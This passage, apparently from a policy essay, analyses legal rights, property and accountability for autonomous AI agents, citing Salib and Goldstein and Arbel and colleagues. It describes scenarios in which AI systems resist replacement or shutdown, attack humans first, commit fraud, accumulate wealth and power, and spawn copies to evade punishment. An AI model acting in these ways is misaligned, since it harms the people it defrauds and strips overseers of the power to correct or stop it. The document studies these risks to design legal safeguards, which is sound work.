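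### Rights as a reason to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make a more ambitious case for admission. They consider future systems that are at least as capable as people and whose aims differ somewhat from ours. Under current law, such a system would be its maker's property. A company would want to replace an AI that shared 40% of its goals with one that shared 80%, and the AI would have a reason to resist. Each side would then gain by disabling the other first.

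Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the following illustration, with invented numbers, humans receive the first figure in each pair and AIs the second:

| | AIs keep the peace | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other side does, each does better by attacking, so they end up with 1 apiece when they could have had 3.

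Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help much, because it already expects to be switched off. A legal right not to be switched off doesn't help much either, because it benefits one side only at the other's expense and the AI can't trust humans to keep honouring it.

One proposal is to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. Humans might trade computing power for a cancer treatment, for example. Courts could enforce billions of ordinary bargains that each make both parties a little richer, although they couldn't enforce a treaty between humans and AIs, since there might be nobody left to sue after a breach. If trade adds 3 to each side's payoff from mutual peace, that payoff rises from 3 to 6, so attacking a peaceful partner for a payoff of 4 is no longer worthwhile.

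This mechanism is plausible, and it explains why trade can succeed where threats fail. But in the illustration, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking (1 instead of 0). Trade therefore makes peace possible but not certain, because each side has to believe that the other will keep to it. A sufficiently powerful AI might also be able to seize everything it would otherwise buy. If that raised its payoff from attacking to 8, trade worth 6 would no longer restrain it.

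Salib and Goldstein reply that people could have something to sell for longer than many expect. Even if AIs become better at every task, they may gain by concentrating on what they do best and leaving the rest to humans. Comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that human work will pay enough to live on. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights won't solve every problem and that conflict could still break out.

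The argument also has little bearing on agents like the phone shop, which pose no threat of war. Their misconduct is ordinary fraud, and the part of the proposal that helps against it is that somebody could sue them.

### Property as power

Property rights would give agents more of the power that makes them dangerous. Courts would protect an agent's savings from theft and enforce its contracts, and the agent could spend the money on more computing power. In the terms of Salib and Goldstein's model, the rights that make peace more profitable could also make an attack more likely to succeed.

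Even agents that obey the law could accumulate a great deal of wealth. Suppose they start with 1% of all wealth and reinvest everything at 10% a year, while human wealth grows by 3% a year. They would own half of all wealth after about 70 years, or after about 30 if they earned 20%. They would never retire or divide an estate among heirs. Taxes could slow this if legislatures passed them in time, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

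Companies already live indefinitely and pursue profit, but people own their shares and a court can jail a director. A self-sovereign agent with rights would have no human owner and no director to jail.

### Does having assets make an agent accountable?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "A-corp", a company that AI agents run but identifiable humans own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its acts would need a secure digital certificate, so a court could tell what the company had done without knowing how many agents were running it.

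They want to penalise the agents as well as the owners. They write that if the law could punish only Wal-Mart when an employee went on a killing spree, it would miss the employee, who was best placed to prevent the killings. Every agent needs money and computing power to achieve its aims. An A-corp that caused harm would lose some of both, so the agents running it would be careful whether or not they respected the law.

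An A-corp, like a memberless company, could explain itself in court and lose its assets, so it would meet part of Bovens's definition of accountability. But the threat of losing assets influences an agent's conduct only if the agent has goals beyond its current job, expects to be caught, and stands to lose more than it can gain.

The last two conditions are hard to meet. Suppose a fraud brings in G, and the agent has probability q of being caught and losing both G and its other assets, A. The fraud pays on average unless A is at least G × (1 − q) / q. For the phone shop's $120,000 and a one-in-four chance of being caught, the agent would need at least $360,000 in other assets. An agent with $500 has too little to lose for the penalty to deter it. Fines may even make a poor agent behave worse. In the simulated economy of *Claude Coke*, financial pressure pushed agents towards harmful tools.

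Arbel and colleagues also rely on selection. They expect badly governed A-corps to lose their money and disappear, leaving those whose agents pursue coherent aims. But selection would remove fraudulent A-corps only if courts took more from them than they gained by fraud.

Hu and Rong object that an A-corp gives a court a legal entity to act against but no control over the software, so the owners may take the blame for conduct they couldn't have prevented. The objection is correct for agents that have already left the company's control. A court can still restrain other agents by seizing the A-corp's money and computing resources.

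### Do copies defeat punishment?

An AI agent might avoid punishment by having a copy take its place, which a person can't do. For example, if a travel agent's AI has the goal that customers get their flights, shutting down the copy that broke the law may not deter it, because another copy can book them. Shutdown is a stronger deterrent if the agent's goal is to book the flights itself. Arbel and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell from outside which kind of goal an agent has.

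They reply that a copy has no legal identity or money of its own, so the original has to share its assets with each copy, and that model weights can't do anything without computing power. This is a good answer if agents can buy what they need only through an A-corp. It is weaker if a copy can pay from an anonymous wallet or run on hacked machines.

An agent could also exploit the system by making lawful copies of itself. With $360,000 at stake, it could give ten copies $1,000 each, have each run a fraudulent shop, and lose at most $10,000. Human businesses similarly put risky ventures into separate subsidiaries. A law could require a minimum deposit for each new agent and make the parent liable for its copies. The links between parent and child IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 would help prove which agent is the parent. Punishment could then still work despite copying, but it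 would depend on a register that, unlike ERC-8004, agents can't easily bypass.

### The case for prohibition

Prohibition does not require anyone to predict which agents will behave. If it is worth waiting before granting a permission that may be hard to withdraw, it is especially worth waiting before giving agents property rights, since they could use their wealth to lobby against losing those rights. The rule would also be simple to apply, because a cloud company would refuse any customer without a responsible human behind it instead of judging each agent's record.

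Giving AI agents an official identity could also make dishonest ones look respectable. LoPucki worried that registration would disguise memberless companies, and an official identity might likewise have reassured the phone shop's customers. Arbel and colleagues reply that a public register and rules on access to computing and American markets would make such companies easier to police. That may be true of an A-corp, which has a human owner, but it is less convincing for an agent without one.

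Some American states have ruled out legal personality for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny it to animals or parts of nature. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property or managing companies, and would keep responsibility for harm with people and organisations.

These laws deny agents legal status but don't stop anyone from running them. An agent in Idaho can still control a wallet, because the blockchain checks its key, not its legal status. The three laws in force probably don't prevent a company from following a program's decisions either, since the company is the legal person and the program is only how it decides. The Ohio bill addresses this more directly.

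Victims can still have a remedy if the law denies agents legal personality. American prosecutors can bring a case against property itself, and courts have long been able to arrest a ship over a debt without first finding its owner. A court could seize the phone shop's coins in the same way. This weakens the claim that agents must have rights before the law can reach them, although seizure is less useful to a business that wants to enforce a contract with an agent.

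A ban would also be hard to enforce. Hu and Rong note that Bitcoin miners moved abroad when China banned mining in 2021, and self-funding agents could move more easily because they have no machines to ship. A ban would work best if the main cloud companies, model suppliers and stablecoin issuers applied it everywhere they do business. Even then, some people would take money to be named as the responsible human, as nominee directors already do for shell companies. The law would have to make them answer for the agents they vouched for, and require a deposit large enough to deter people from lending their names.
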